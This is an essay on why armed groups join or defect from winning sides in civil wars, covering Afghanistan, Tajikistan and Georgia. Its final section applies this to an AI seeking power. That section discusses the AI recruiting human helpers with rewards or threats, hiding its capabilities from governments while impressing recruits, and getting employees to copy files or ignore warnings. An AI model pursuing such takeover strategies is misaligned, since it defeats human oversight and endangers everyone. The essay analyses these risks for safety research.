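Ethnic defection means joining an organization that fights the one claiming to represent one's ethnic group. In *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*, Stathis Kalyvas (2008) argues that it depends largely on who controls the territory and how much violence the insurgents have already used. A government that holds an area can protect and pay local recruits, and insurgents who have killed members of their own community give survivors a reason to seek that protection. People may therefore defect even if their ethnicity is important to them.

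*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Staniland 2012) puts more weight on fighting among insurgents. Groups under attack by fellow insurgents may turn to the government because no one else can protect them. Members of several Tamil organizations that the Tigers had attacked later worked with the Sri Lankan state, and some Kashmiri militants joined India's side after fighting against a stronger insurgent group.

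The weak group joins the government for protection from its rivals. It might do so even if it expected the government to lose, as long as the government could protect it in the meantime. This differs from bandwagoning, although it could look the same because the government is strong. The prediction is also more precise than Christia's about which groups will switch. The most likely are those losing a fight inside their own camp, even if they have suffered no losses to the government.

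### Which explanations compete with relative power

Local rivalry is the reason that most directly challenges explanations based on the national balance of power, because a group with a local rival can end up joining the weaker side or a side that has more partners than it needs to win. Strength still matters, since a local rival is dangerous only if he is strong enough. It also matters in wars that rebels can't yet win, where they try to dominate their own camp instead of seeking a winning coalition, because they still have to judge whether they can beat each other.

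Money can explain a switch instead of relative power, or alongside it. It is a rival explanation when a group changes sides after losing a salary, without a comparable change in who is winning, as Minawi did after losing his post. A side that is likely to win can also attract a group with a smaller payment, in which case money and relative power both contribute. Outside sponsors mostly influence switching by changing how strong each side is, unless they choose their clients' partners or use those clients to fight their own wars.

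Loyalty, too, usually adds to the explanation based on relative power, because it determines how many fighters a leader really commands and how many he would keep after switching sides. It competes with that explanation when it rules out a partner who would have helped the group win, as may have happened between Tito's Partisans and the Ustashe.

Al-Goba's case can't show which motive matters most, because he had a rival in the RSF, a grievance about promotion and reportedly an offer of money, all of which gave him reason to leave. Cases in which the motives conflict are more informative. When Safana joined the RSF in 2023, he sided with the men who had imprisoned him, so either tribal ties or his prospects there must have outweighed the grudge.

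## What armed groups do when one side is clearly winning

Money, local rivalry and loyalty can all influence which side a group takes while the outcome of a war is uncertain. When one side is far ahead, a group must also consider what would happen to it if it lost. Christia expects even groups that fear a strong ally to join one that is about to win outright. This exception could apply to much of what happens in the last months of a civil war.

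### Why staying out stops working

Once the other groups can't defeat the strongest side even together, opposing it no longer protects a group's share of power. A group can still make itself hard to defeat and use that to bargain for better terms, but the leading side will offer worse terms as other groups surrender.

Resistance can collapse even before that point, while the other groups are still strong enough together to stop the leading side, because each must trust the others to keep fighting. Suppose three groups can stop the leading side only if all of them resist. If they succeed, each keeps a share of power worth $10 million, and if they fail, each gets nothing. The leading side offers each group $5 million to join now. If a group thinks each of the other two is 80 percent likely to keep fighting, resisting is worth $6.4 million to it. If that estimate falls to 70 percent, resisting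 is worth only $4.9 million, and the group should join the leading side.

A group that doubts the leading side's offer will hold out for longer, but fear of betrayal won't stop it from joining eventually. If it sees only a 50 percent chance that the leading side will pay, the offer is worth $2.5 million, and the group should resist until its confidence in each of the others falls below 50 percent.

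### Do states join the stronger side?

Scholars of relations between states have long disagreed about this choice. Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East from 1955 to 1979 for *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) and concluded that states usually balance against the most threatening state, which is not always the most powerful. A state is more threatening if it is nearby, well armed for attack, or apparently aggressive. His reasoning resembles Christia's, since he thinks it is safer to join partners who can't dominate you than to rely on the goodwill of one who can.

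Walt also argued that states are more likely to bandwagon when they are weak, when they have no allies within reach, or when the result of a war looks certain. Weak states add little to a defensive alliance and may suffer badly for joining it. In the last case, states may leave the losing side, as Romania and Bulgaria left Germany in 1944.

Randall Schweller replied in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that Walt had looked mainly at how states respond to threats. A state that joins the stronger side for gain may not be under threat, so Walt's approach would miss it. Italy, for example, entered the Second World War in June 1940, when France was almost beaten, hoping to share the gains. Schweller argued that states content with what they have tend to balance against a rising power, while those that want more tend to join it. Near the end of a war, states may join the winner for a share of the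 gains or because they fear punishment if they don't.

Walt and Schweller disagree less about the end of a war than about its earlier stages, when Schweller expects ambitious states to join a side that is rising but hasn't yet won. Armed groups differ from states in ways that support both arguments. Few of them are content with what they have, which fits Schweller's argument. But an armed group that joins the winner may have to live under the winner's government, while a state usually keeps its own territory and army, so armed groups have more reason for the caution Walt describes.

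### The Taliban's advance, 1996–1998

After the Taliban took Kabul in September 1996, their remaining opponents allied against them. In October, Massoud, Dostum and Karim Khalili, who now led the Hazara party Wahdat, formed a joint defense council. The three had fought one another in the previous four years. Their forces soon retook ground north of Kabul but lost it again in January 1997.

The council was weakest inside Dostum's own movement. Malik blamed Dostum for the 1996 murder of his brother, a powerful Uzbek commander. When Malik made his pact with the Taliban in May 1997, Dostum fled abroad, and the Taliban entered Mazar-i-Sharif without defeating Dostum's army. Pakistan recognized them as Afghanistan's government almost at once, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates followed, and the war looked nearly over to outside observers.

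According to MIT News, Malik had expected more power than the deal gave him. The Taliban offered him the post of deputy foreign minister in Kabul, far from his own men, and began disarming fighters in the city. Hazara fighters resisted, and Malik's men joined them. The Taliban lost hundreds of men in the fighting, and Malik's forces later killed about 2,000 Taliban prisoners.

Malik's reversal supports Christia's account better than his pact with the Taliban does. He turned against them as soon as they began disarming his allies, while those allies still had weapons and were nearby. If he had waited until the Taliban had disarmed the city, he would have had only their word to rely on, much as Mazari did in 1995. But the pact fits Schweller's account better, because Malik joined the advancing side out of a personal feud and the hope of replacing Dostum.

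The northern alliance split after the victory in Mazar-i-Sharif. Dostum returned later in 1997 and drove Malik out, and Uzbek and Hazara forces fought each other for control of the city. The Taliban still held Kunduz, in the northeast, and attacked from the west in July 1998. They captured Dostum's base and then, on 8 August, Mazar-i-Sharif, with help from local commanders who changed sides. Taliban fighters then killed many civilians, mostly Hazaras. Human Rights Watch estimated at least 2,000 deaths and reported that the new Taliban governor blamed the Hazaras for the killings of 1997.

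The Taliban took Bamiyan, the main town of the Hazara highlands, in September, and by that fall they held almost 90 percent of Afghanistan. Christia attributes this partly to the constantly shifting alliances among their opponents, which kept any other group from gaining the upper hand and let the Taliban persuade many factions to join them. Even when the Taliban first reached Kabul, many of their men had previously fought for other groups.

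Muhammad Akbari, the Hazara leader who had broken with Mazari, came to terms with the Taliban after Bamiyan fell, while Khalili's faction kept fighting. Both men led Hazaras and faced the same national balance of power, so neither identity nor relative power alone explains the difference.

### Why Massoud refused

By the end of 1998, Massoud was the only major commander who still held a large, continuous territory. In an interview in August 2001, he said the Taliban had offered to make him prime minister if he joined them. He said he had refused because he disagreed with them about the basic principles of society and government.

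Massoud may have meant this, but he also had a better alternative to submitting than most of the commanders who submitted. The Panjshir valley was easy to defend, and his territory bordered Tajikistan, through which he received weapons from Russia and Iran. He could therefore hold out even though he could not win, and a change abroad might still improve his position.

Massoud's supply line also affected the war in Tajikistan. Tajik rebels could shelter on his side of the border until 1997. Jesse Driscoll, a political scientist who studied the former Soviet republics, links the timing of Tajikistan's peace agreement that year to the loss of this shelter, which followed a change in Russian policy toward Massoud. It became harder for the Tajik rebels to refuse to join the winning side because of the same help that let Massoud hold out in Afghanistan.

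### The changes of side in late 2001

On 9 September 2001, two days before al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, two of its agents posing as journalists killed Massoud. The United States began bombing the Taliban on 7 October and supported the northern forces he had led. Those forces were now likely to win the war, but most Taliban commanders didn't switch sides at once.

For about a month the front lines hardly moved. In late October Abdul Haq, a well-known Pashtun commander from the war against the Soviets, crossed from Pakistan into Afghanistan to persuade others to turn against the Taliban. The Taliban caught and executed him. His death showed commanders how dangerous it was to change sides before the Taliban had begun to lose ground.

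Mazar-i-Sharif fell on 9 November, Herat on 12 November and Kabul on 13 November. Commanders across the country changed sides or went home. In Kunduz, thousands of Afghan Taliban surrendered or switched in late November. Many of the foreign fighters with them had nowhere to go, so they wanted to hold out. The Taliban abandoned Kandahar, their last major city, on 7 December.

Money helped persuade commanders to switch sides. Bob Woodward reports in *Bush at War* (2002) that the CIA spent about $70 million in cash in Afghanistan, some of it to win them over. But the CIA's first team had arrived with cash in late September, so money alone doesn't explain why most of the switching came in November. A better explanation is that each commander waited for proof that the Taliban were losing. The fall of Mazar-i-Sharif gave all of them that proof at the same time, much as a small loss of confidence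 ends the resistance in the three-group example.

### A lottery for the winners' rewards

The Afghan cases show when commanders joined a winning side but give less evidence of what they gained. Driscoll (2014) examines this in *Warlord Politics After the Post-Soviet Wars*, which covers Georgia and Tajikistan, where civil wars broke out soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. In both countries, the militia leaders who won control of the capital gave the top position to a civilian. The Georgian warlords Tengiz Kitovani and Jabba Ioseliani brought back Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister. In Tajikistan, the commanders of the Popular Front coalition chose Emomali Rakhmonov, a little-known farm director, about a month before their forces took the capital in December 1992. Driscoll asks why armed men would install a president who might later turn them against each other.

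His answer is a two-stage game in which no one ever disarms. Each warlord first decides whether to keep fighting or help install a president. If too few help, the war goes on, and those who helped are slightly worse off than those who fought. If enough help, foreign governments recognize the new regime and send aid, so there is more to divide. The president then chooses only as many warlords as he needs to stay in power. He pays each of them what that warlord would expect to gain from a coup and gives the others nothing.

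Suppose a president needs the support of four out of ten equally strong warlords. Peace raises the wealth they can divide from $70 million to $100 million. A warlord who attempts a coup has a 12 percent chance of seizing the whole $100 million, and the attempt costs him $2 million, so a coup is worth $10 million to him on average. The president therefore pays four warlords $10 million each and keeps $60 million.

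A warlord who stays out can still earn $5 million, perhaps from smuggling. If eight join, each has an even chance of being one of the four chosen, who get $10 million each, so joining is also worth $5 million. If a ninth joined, the value of joining would fall to $4.4 million, so the ninth warlord does better by staying out. But if a neighboring state closes its border and a warlord who stays out can earn only $3 million, all ten join. Joining is then worth $4 million on average, although six of the ten will get nothing.

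The ten warlords would have been better off if they had all kept fighting. Each would then have expected $5 million, which is a tenth of the $70 million less $2 million in costs. But no warlord can restart the general war by himself. Once enough of the others have joined the winner, he can expect $4 million if he joins too and $3 million if he keeps fighting. He may therefore join even if he doesn't trust the winner and wishes the coalition had never formed.

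In the model, too many groups join the strongest side, and the president then reduces the coalition to the number he needs. The smallest winning coalition therefore results from his removing members, rather than from groups refusing to join. The warlords already inside would prefer others to stay out, as Riker would expect, because each newcomer lowers their chance of keeping a place.

A president doesn't always emerge in the model. With the same numbers, it is also stable for all ten warlords to keep fighting, because a warlord who backs a president alone only weakens himself. In Driscoll's account, local politics determines which outcome occurs. He also treats the warlords as interchangeable, which keeps the model simple but means it can't explain who wins a place in the coalition.

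### The struggle for a place

Ioseliani and Kitovani understood the risk. Kitovani reportedly predicted that Shevardnadze would have them on a leash or in jail within five years, though Driscoll thinks the wording is probably apocryphal. Kitovani became defense minister, and Ioseliani's men took posts in the Interior Ministry. The authorities arrested Kitovani in January 1995. In August a car bomb nearly killed Shevardnadze, and most observers blamed Ioseliani and the head of the security service. Ioseliani's followers in the Interior Ministry immediately competed to arrest him.

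Fighting within the winning side got worse after it took the capital. More militias appeared in Tbilisi and in Dushanbe, the Tajik capital, because the prospect of foreign aid and government jobs had made a place in the coalition more valuable. Commanders fought over checkpoints and markets to show that they were too strong to leave out. Of 173 former militia members Driscoll interviewed, 35 percent changed commanders at least once during the war, and 47 percent did so after it.

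Militias in Tbilisi and Dushanbe shrank quickly once people knew who would stay in power. The failed attack on Shevardnadze settled this in Georgia, as did the November 1994 election in Tajikistan. After the election, Rakhmonov promoted his closest supporters, and Russia sent money that let him pay government salaries for the first time since independence. Fighters then left the losing commanders, who could no longer offer them jobs, within days.

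### What happened to 97 Tajik commanders

Driscoll (2009), in *Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars?*, an early draft of the article he published in 2012, identifies 97 men who led their own forces during Tajikistan's civil war. Between 1992 and 1997, 58 of them joined the state, usually by taking a post in one of the security ministries. By December 2006, only 16 of the 58 were still part of the state.

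Not all of the other 42 were betrayed. A few retired, and some moved to civilian posts or lost their jobs but stayed in public life. In about a quarter of the cases, the commander's service ended with his death. Many of those who lost their positions later died violently, went to prison or fled the country. Driscoll estimates that half of the commanders who joined would last less than 6.7 years.

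Most of the 39 commanders who never joined died during the war, though a few escaped to Afghanistan, disappeared into organized crime or refused to compromise. These deaths don't prove that joining was safer, since some of the commanders died before they could join.

Early and late joiners fared about equally well. In 1992, 34 commanders joined with the victorious Popular Front. Another 24 came from the opposition under the 1997 peace agreement, which reserved 30 percent of the positions in the security ministries for their side. The later group kept their posts slightly longer, but the difference disappears once Driscoll accounts for the regions the commanders came from.

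Waiting could still be harmful. To join in 1997, an opposition commander had to survive five years of war, so this group probably included the most capable and best protected of the men who had held out. The data also cover only 58 commanders, which may be too few to show a moderate difference between the two groups.

Three characteristics did predict how long a commander would last.

| Commanders with this characteristic | Median years in the state forces | Median for all others |
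|---|---|---|
| Ties to Uzbekistan | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| Birth in Gorno-Badakhshan, in the eastern mountains | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| A career in the Soviet army, police or KGB | 11.6 | 6.3 |

The winners removed their most dangerous allies faster than their former enemies. Nine of the ten commanders with ties to Uzbekistan had fought for the Popular Front, including its founder. Driscoll argues that Rakhmonov's faction feared these commanders would help Uzbekistan take control. None of the commanders from Gorno-Badakhshan had fought for the Popular Front, but half of the 16 men still in the state forces in 2006 came from that region.

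### When winners keep their promises

A commander had some protection as long as the government still needed him, as Mahmud Khoudobourdiev's career shows. He had helped install Rakhmonov and later ruled a southern district as his own. In early 1996 he and another commander surrounded Dushanbe, and Rakhmonov gave in, appointing one of them to the Presidential Guard and the other to a lucrative trade post. Opposition commanders later joined the government's forces under the peace agreement, so Rakhmonov no longer needed Khoudobourdiev. When Khoudobourdiev tried again in August 1997, the enlarged government forces defeated him.

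Weapons helped a joiner most when he could use them to defend his home but not to seize the capital. The commanders from Gorno-Badakhshan controlled remote mountain valleys that the government could hardly enter, and a revolt there didn't threaten the president. Driscoll adds that they had no foreign patron and that leaders in Dushanbe profited from the drug trade through the region. An army near the capital gave its commander more leverage, as it did Khoudobourdiev in 1996, but it also gave the president a stronger reason to get rid of him.

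A group that keeps its weapons also has more reason to believe the promise. Rakhmonov ignored parts of the 1997 agreement, but the war didn't resume, because most of the rebel commanders had kept their men and were earning more inside the state than they could outside it. The agreement lasted as long as both sides preferred it to fighting. Tito's Partisans promised much less in 1944, when their amnesties let individuals live but gave the organizations those individuals belonged to no share of power.

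Barbara Walter puts more weight on outsiders, arguing in *Committing to Peace* (2002) that negotiations often fail because the warring parties can rarely create credible guarantees themselves. Driscoll's book, *Warlords and Coalition Politics in Post-Soviet States*, denies that guarantees from Russia or the United Nations affected the outcome in Georgia and Tajikistan. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Walter's problem is most severe when rebels must disarm, and Driscoll's warlords didn't disarm. The Croats and Muslims in Bosnia, by contrast, had NATO troops to enforce their settlement.

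Driscoll may still underrate Russia's role. Russia helped Rakhmonov fight the rebels who stayed out, which made refusing to join less attractive, though it didn't promise to punish him if he cheated the rebels. In Georgia, by contrast, it protected the separatist leaders of Abkhazia and South Ossetia so well that Shevardnadze could offer them nothing better. The UK government's *Tajikistan case study* also warns that the Tajik settlement would be hard to repeat where ethnic divisions are deeper or foreign powers disagree.

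A foreign patron can make a joiner less safe, as it did for the commanders with ties to Uzbekistan. A winner that depends on a foreign power also may not be free to keep its promises. Taliban leaders negotiated the surrender of Kandahar with Hamid Karzai, Afghanistan's incoming leader, but US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld rejected any deal that would let the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, live freely. Mohammad Fazl, a senior Taliban commander who surrendered to Dostum in the north, spent more than twelve years in American detention at Guantánamo Bay.

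### The stage at which groups hold back

Armed groups in these wars were most reluctant to join the strongest side while they could still hope to stop it. Dostum, Massoud and Khalili allied against the Taliban within weeks of its capture of Kabul, and Malik switched back while he still had armed allies in the same city. Once defeat looked close, most commanders submitted, fled or changed sides, and in 2001 many did so within a few weeks.

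Massoud, the clearest exception, had a defensible valley and an open border. Other leaders might also have refused to join the winner if they had had the same advantages. The number of groups that join a winner therefore reflects their lack of alternatives as much as their willingness. The Tajik figures have the same limitation. Of the 97 commanders, 60 percent joined, but most of the rest died, so the data can't show how many would have kept refusing if it had been safe.

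Driscoll's cases also begin only after the Popular Front and the Georgian warlords had taken their capitals, so his evidence can't show how long groups hesitated before the scramble for places started. It does show that those who joined still distrusted the government. Many Tajik fighters entered the security services expecting to get better guns, which would make it easier to return to the mountains if the government broke its word.

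## Whether people would hold back from joining a dominant AI

Armed groups sometimes leave a winning alliance because they fear what their strongest partner will do after victory. The same reasoning gives some hope that people would refuse to help an AI take power, even if it promised them rewards, because an AI that strong could break its promises once it had won.

No AI has yet made a bid for power in which people had to choose a side, so there is no direct evidence of how they would choose, and the civil wars are only an analogy. Commanders in those wars were responding to stronger human rivals, who still needed soldiers and officials after they won, whereas an AI might not need anyone.

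*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes what would make an AI a strategic threat to humanity. Its goals would have to differ at least somewhat from what people want, which researchers call misalignment. It would also need to take people's reactions into account when planning and have at least moderate power to act in the real world. How people should respond to an offer from such an AI depends first on how strong it is.

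### How much power the AI has

An AI that is still fairly weak may need human partners, for example to keep its computers running, give it access to restricted systems or hide what it is doing. The commitment problem arises here too, because the AI has a reason to treat its partners well only while it needs them. Careful partners would ask for their rewards early and refuse any task that would let the AI do without them.

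If the AI is stronger than any other party but weaker than all of them together, coalition theory predicts that the others will resist it. In the formal model, the players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 combine to exclude the player with 10. Governments, companies and armies would have the same reason to unite against the AI, since each would be safer among rivals of similar strength than as the AI's junior partner. The AI may still be recruiting at this stage, so some people would receive offers from it while others organized against it.

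An AI stronger than everyone combined is in the position of the player with 13. The theory predicts only that the AI needs no partners, not that people would refuse to join it. In fact, Christia expects armed groups to join a side that is about to win outright. Refusing wouldn't change much either, because the AI would win anyway.

However, a side that is able to win a war may still do better by making a deal. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war between humans and AIs that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect to get 40 percent of the resources on average by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI were certain to win but the war still destroyed 20 percent, it would get 80 percent by fighting, so it would still be better off with a deal that gave it 90 percent and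 left humans 10 percent.

The AI might also gain from trade. It could be better than people at every task and still prefer to leave some work to them, because its time and computing power would be more useful elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein conclude that cooperation fails completely only with what they call a high-power AI, which can win while losing almost nothing and has nothing to gain from trading with humans. They write that humans would die whether or not they granted such a system rights.

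The model treats humanity as a single player, which leaves out the main subject of coalition theory. An AI could offer a few people a large reward for helping it defeat the rest, instead of making peace with everyone. That deal could attract them even if it was bad for humanity as a whole.

### One person's choice

A simple calculation illustrates when such an offer would be worth accepting for one person who can't noticeably change who wins. The values are invented, and the calculation doesn't come from any published study.

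| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI wins, whatever this person does | Varies |
| s | Reward the AI promises | 10 |
| k | Chance that the AI pays it after winning | 0.2 |
| L | Penalty for having joined if the AI loses | 5 |
| h | Value to a person who stayed out if humans win | 4 |
| r | Value to a person who stayed out if the AI wins | 0 |

The expected values are:

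joining = p × k × s − (1 − p) × L

staying out = (1 − p) × h + p × r

If the AI has an even chance of winning, joining is worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 and staying out is worth 2. If it has a 90 percent chance, joining is worth 1.3 and staying out 0.4. The two are equal when the AI's chance of winning, p, is 9/11, so joining is better above about 82 percent.

This person thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the AI will cheat, and joins anyway. Distrust only delays joining, because staying out is worth nothing if the AI wins. As p rises, even a very doubtful promise becomes attractive. When the AI has a 95 percent chance of winning, the person should join if the chance of payment is more than about 5 percent. When the AI has a 99 percent chance, that threshold falls to about 1 percent.

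The result changes greatly with r, the treatment of those who stay out.

| How bystanders fare if the AI wins (r) | Joining pays once p exceeds |
|---|---|
| −5 | 56% |
| 0 | 82% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 95% |
| 2 | Never |

Someone who joins a winning AI has a 20 percent chance of receiving 10, so the promised reward is worth 2 on average. If bystanders also get 2, joining brings no advantage if the AI wins and still brings a penalty if it loses. When the AI is almost certain to win, the penalty hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether the AI treats joiners better than bystanders.

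The last row assumes that a joiner whom the AI cheats gets nothing, while bystanders get 2. That could happen if the AI saw its former helpers as a danger, as Tajikistan's government did with many of the commanders who had brought it to power. But a single person may be no more dangerous to the AI than anyone else. If cheated joiners get the same 2 as bystanders, joining is worth more, and it becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 85 percent.

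### What a winning AI would do with bystanders

Nobody can estimate r with any confidence. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that future AI systems may meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, partly because current models are already much nicer, more patient and more honest. If so, people who stayed out might fare reasonably well. The version of the note posted for discussion also gives a strong reason for doubt. An AI that has seized power has done something its makers tried to prevent, which suggests that they also failed to give it the values they intended.

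The two uncertain quantities, k and r, are probably related, because an AI decent enough to keep its promises may also be decent to everyone else. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of giving joiners the promised reward of 10, and bystanders get 8. Joining a winning AI is then worth 9 on average, only slightly more than staying out, so a person should join only if the AI's chance of winning is above 90 percent. An AI that cares about neither promises nor people gives joiners and bystanders nothing, so joining it is never worthwhile.

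Joining is therefore most attractive when the AI rewards its helpers but neglects or harms everyone else. Many human rulers have behaved this way because they needed to keep their supporters loyal. A dominant AI wouldn't need loyal supporters, so it would have less reason to treat helpers better than other people. This is the best argument that people would hold back, but it applies only if they believe helpers would get no special treatment.

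Threats could persuade people to join. With r at −5, a person should join once the AI has a 64 percent chance of winning, even with no chance of a reward. The AI would have to make the threat believable, which could be hard because punishing millions of harmless people after a victory might not benefit it. But someone afraid for their family might join rather than take the risk.

### People who bring no army

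Dostum could weigh how his militia would affect the balance of power in Afghanistan, but a single software engineer usually can't make a similar calculation about joining a dominant AI. This makes joining more tempting in one respect, since the engineer can take the reward without feeling responsible for the outcome. But if thousands of people reason this way, together they may give the AI a victory that each of them assumed would happen anyway.

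Suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning if nobody helps it and a 90 percent chance if most people do. With the original values, if nobody helps, staying out is worth 2.8 and joining −2.9, so each person does better to refuse. If most people help, staying out is worth 0.4 and joining 1.3, so each person does better to join. Everyone would then have been better off if they had all refused, but no one can make that happen alone.

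Economists call this kind of situation an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate only if the others will. Salib and Goldstein find the same structure in relations between humans and AIs once the two can trade. An alliance against an AI also has this structure, since each member must trust the others to keep resisting.

Unlike the engineer, a person who controls access to an AI company's most important systems, or who commands part of an army, might change p substantially. If such a person raises the AI's chance of winning by 10 percentage points by joining, the threshold falls from 82 percent to about 75 percent. That person can also more easily demand payment before helping.

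Individuals can also hide their help. A militia that changes sides has to fight for its new ally, but an employee could help an AI by copying a file or ignoring a warning. If secrecy reduces the expected penalty for backing a losing AI from 5 to 1, joining is worthwhile when the AI's chance of winning is above 71 percent. The RSF punished defectors' relatives, but a government can punish people only for help it discovers.

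Harsh penalties discourage people from joining, but they also discourage those who have already joined from leaving. Tito's amnesties in 1944 made it easier for enemy soldiers to switch to his side, because they no longer had to expect a trial. A government facing a dangerous AI might similarly gain more from a confession by someone who helped it than from punishing that person.

The calculation also leaves out people who don't want a reward. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* reports on a paper for Britain's AI safety summit in which terrorists or "AI sympathizers" deliberately help an AI escape human control. Someone who thinks AI rule would be good, or who wants to cause destruction, would be satisfied by the AI's victory alone, so they don't need to trust any promise and k hardly matters. In Colombia, fighters who joined for ideological reasons were among the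 least likely to desert, and an AI's most committed human helpers might be similarly hard to bribe back.

Other people may help an AI without knowing it, so fear of a powerful partner can't hold them back. The AI could hire a contractor for an ordinary job or send instructions that appear to come from a manager.

### An AI can replace its partners

After a civil war, the winner still needs people to collect taxes, guard roads and fight the next rebellion. In Driscoll's model, the president keeps as many warlords as he needs to stay in power. An AI might need none, because it could copy itself or build machines to do the work.

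*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company in March 2028 that has automated all of its software engineering. Most of its human engineers have lost their old jobs, and a few researchers coordinate large numbers of AI agents. An AI there that needed human help would have few people to persuade, and each would know that the AI had already replaced most of their colleagues.

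An engineer in that position has less reason than a warlord to expect lasting influence. The engineer may get something immediate by bargaining, but a promised role in the AI's future government would have little value. A warlord can go back to the mountains with his men if the government cheats him, as many Tajik fighters planned to do, but an engineer without access to the AI's systems has no comparable threat.

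This affects k more than p. As the AI becomes stronger, it is more likely to win but has less need to reward the people who join it, so whether people join depends on which changes faster. In the original example, people will keep holding back only if the chance of being rewarded falls roughly in proportion to the AI's chance of losing. If the AI's chance of losing drops from 20 percent to 1 percent, but the chance that it rewards people who join drops only from 20 percent to 5 percent, a person who was right to stay out at first should now join.

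### When there are several AIs

Most of the discussion so far assumes one AI and many humans. With several AIs of different strengths, the situation looks more like an ordinary multiparty war, in which a weaker AI and human institutions could combine to defeat the strongest AI.

An early AI could fear a later one for the same reason that a weak armed group fears a strong ally. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny and colleagues argue that a deal with humans may be the best option for AIs that conspire against them but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. They think an AI strong enough to take over probably wouldn't accept a deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that humans and an early AI both want to prevent a takeover by later AIs, since neither can be confident that later AIs will share its goals.

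This possible alliance could fail if the AIs trust each other more than they trust people. Copies of the same system might have the same goals and communicate easily, which could make them much more cohesive than an armed group. Salib and Goldstein warn that an AI that can coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have enough reason to cooperate with humans. Counting those copies as separate parties would make the AI side look more divided than it is.

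The AIs may also work for human rivals. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers how a small group of people could use AI to seize power. Someone invited to join such a group would judge the promises of its human leader, even if the AI did most of the work. The recruit might trust the leader and still be cheated, because the leader might not control the AI. One reader argued in a comment on the paper that someone who seizes power through AI has to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it under control.

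The leader of the coup is then like a weak partner in a winning alliance. He may think he leads the coalition, but the AI could expel him once the human opposition is gone. Some potential coup leaders might hold back if they understood this. But they would have to recognize the AI as a separate party with its own goals, and a leader who saw it as a tool might notice the danger too late.

### When no one knows who is stronger

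People can respond sensibly to an AI's power only if they have some idea how powerful it is. Armed groups often misjudge each other's strength, but they can at least see who holds a city. An AI's main advantages might be abilities it has never used in public. People could also overestimate an AI's power because it gets impressive results in one field, even if those results don't help it take or hold power.

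An AI seeking power would want to look weak to governments that could still shut it down, but strong to possible recruits, who are more likely to join if they expect it to win. It could try to show its abilities only to the recruits, but one of them might report it. Recruits would also have to consider that the demonstration might be fake.

Salib and Goldstein argue that such uncertainty makes violent conflict more likely, because two sides that disagree about who would win have trouble finding a compromise. They therefore oppose giving AIs broad privacy rights, which could hide new capabilities. The same uncertainty makes it harder to organize resistance. If some people think the AI is already dominant when others could still stop it together, they may join it or give up too early.

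The balance could also change very quickly. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes an AI company that at first controls its system so well that it doesn't need to offer a deal. After one sudden jump in ability, the system is so strong that no offer the company can make would be enough. Others might have an equally short time to jointly stop an AI. The Taliban's enemies had weeks to form a defense council after Kabul fell, and the council still didn't hold together for long.

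### Can an AI make a promise people would believe?

The hypothesis that people would hold back depends heavily on k. The case against believing an AI resembles the argument about armed groups, but is more extreme. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) distinguishes between giving people rewards and giving them power. A ruler who hands out money or jobs hasn't shared power unless taking them back would harm him. If his partners can't punish him, he has no strategic reason not to push them aside.

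Meng and colleagues describe two ways of imposing that penalty. One is for the ruler to accept institutions that constrain him, such as a court or a legislature. But these are least useful where people most need them, because a promise to respect a weak institution isn't credible. Almost any human institution would be weak against a dominant AI. Salib and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion about a contract in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other, because if either side broke it, the other might not survive to sue.

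The other way is for the partner to keep the means to fight, as most Tajik rebel commanders did after 1997. A human partner might similarly keep the ability to shut down some of the AI's computers. This would make the AI's promise more believable, but it would leave the AI vulnerable, and an AI that expected to become dominant would probably try to take that ability away later.

Partners can sometimes protect each other without weapons. In a model by Roger Myerson that Meng and colleagues summarize, a ruler needs agents to defend him but would prefer not to pay them afterward. The agents foresee this and refuse to work. If the ruler lets them meet in a court or parliament, they can learn when he has cheated one of them and punish him together, so they can believe his promises. An AI could do the same by letting its human helpers talk to each other. But this works only as long as the AI needs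 their future help, and an AI that recruits in secret has a strong reason to keep its helpers apart.

An AI may also be unable to make promises that bind its future self. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers systems that act as if they have different goals in different settings or at different times. Such a system might sincerely offer a reward in one conversation and ignore the offer in the next. If a later version took power instead, it might not regard the promise as its own.

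One argument on the other side is that an AI doesn't have to ask for trust if it pays in advance. Suppose the person in the original example can keep an advance payment whoever wins. If the AI has an even chance of winning, it must pay more than 3.5 to make joining worthwhile, but if its chance is 80 percent, 0.2 is enough.

A dominant AI might also give up very little by keeping a promise. A human ruler who gives an ally a province loses that province, but a reward that seems enormous to one person could be a tiny part of what the AI controls. The AI might keep its promise because it values honesty, or because it wants other powerful parties to see that it keeps its word. But having little to lose isn't a reason to keep a promise, so this argument still depends on the AI's values or on someone else whose opinion matters to it.

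People could also learn from smaller exchanges. Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans might then trade computing power for a cancer treatment, for example. Courts could enforce the contracts, and both sides would have a reason to keep trading because each exchange would benefit them. Over time, these trades could build trust.

A record of honest trading is good evidence of how an AI behaves when it has something to lose by cheating, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave after it had won. As with Christia's armed groups, even an AI that planned to betray everyone would pay its debts while it was weak.

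Salib and Goldstein recognize that an AI could use its property rights to buy weapons or influence and eventually become so strong that it has no reason to cooperate. They suggest giving the AI duties as well, such as disclosing how it uses computing power and not increasing its own abilities without human oversight. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* expresses doubt that giving AIs legal personhood is desirable or feasible.

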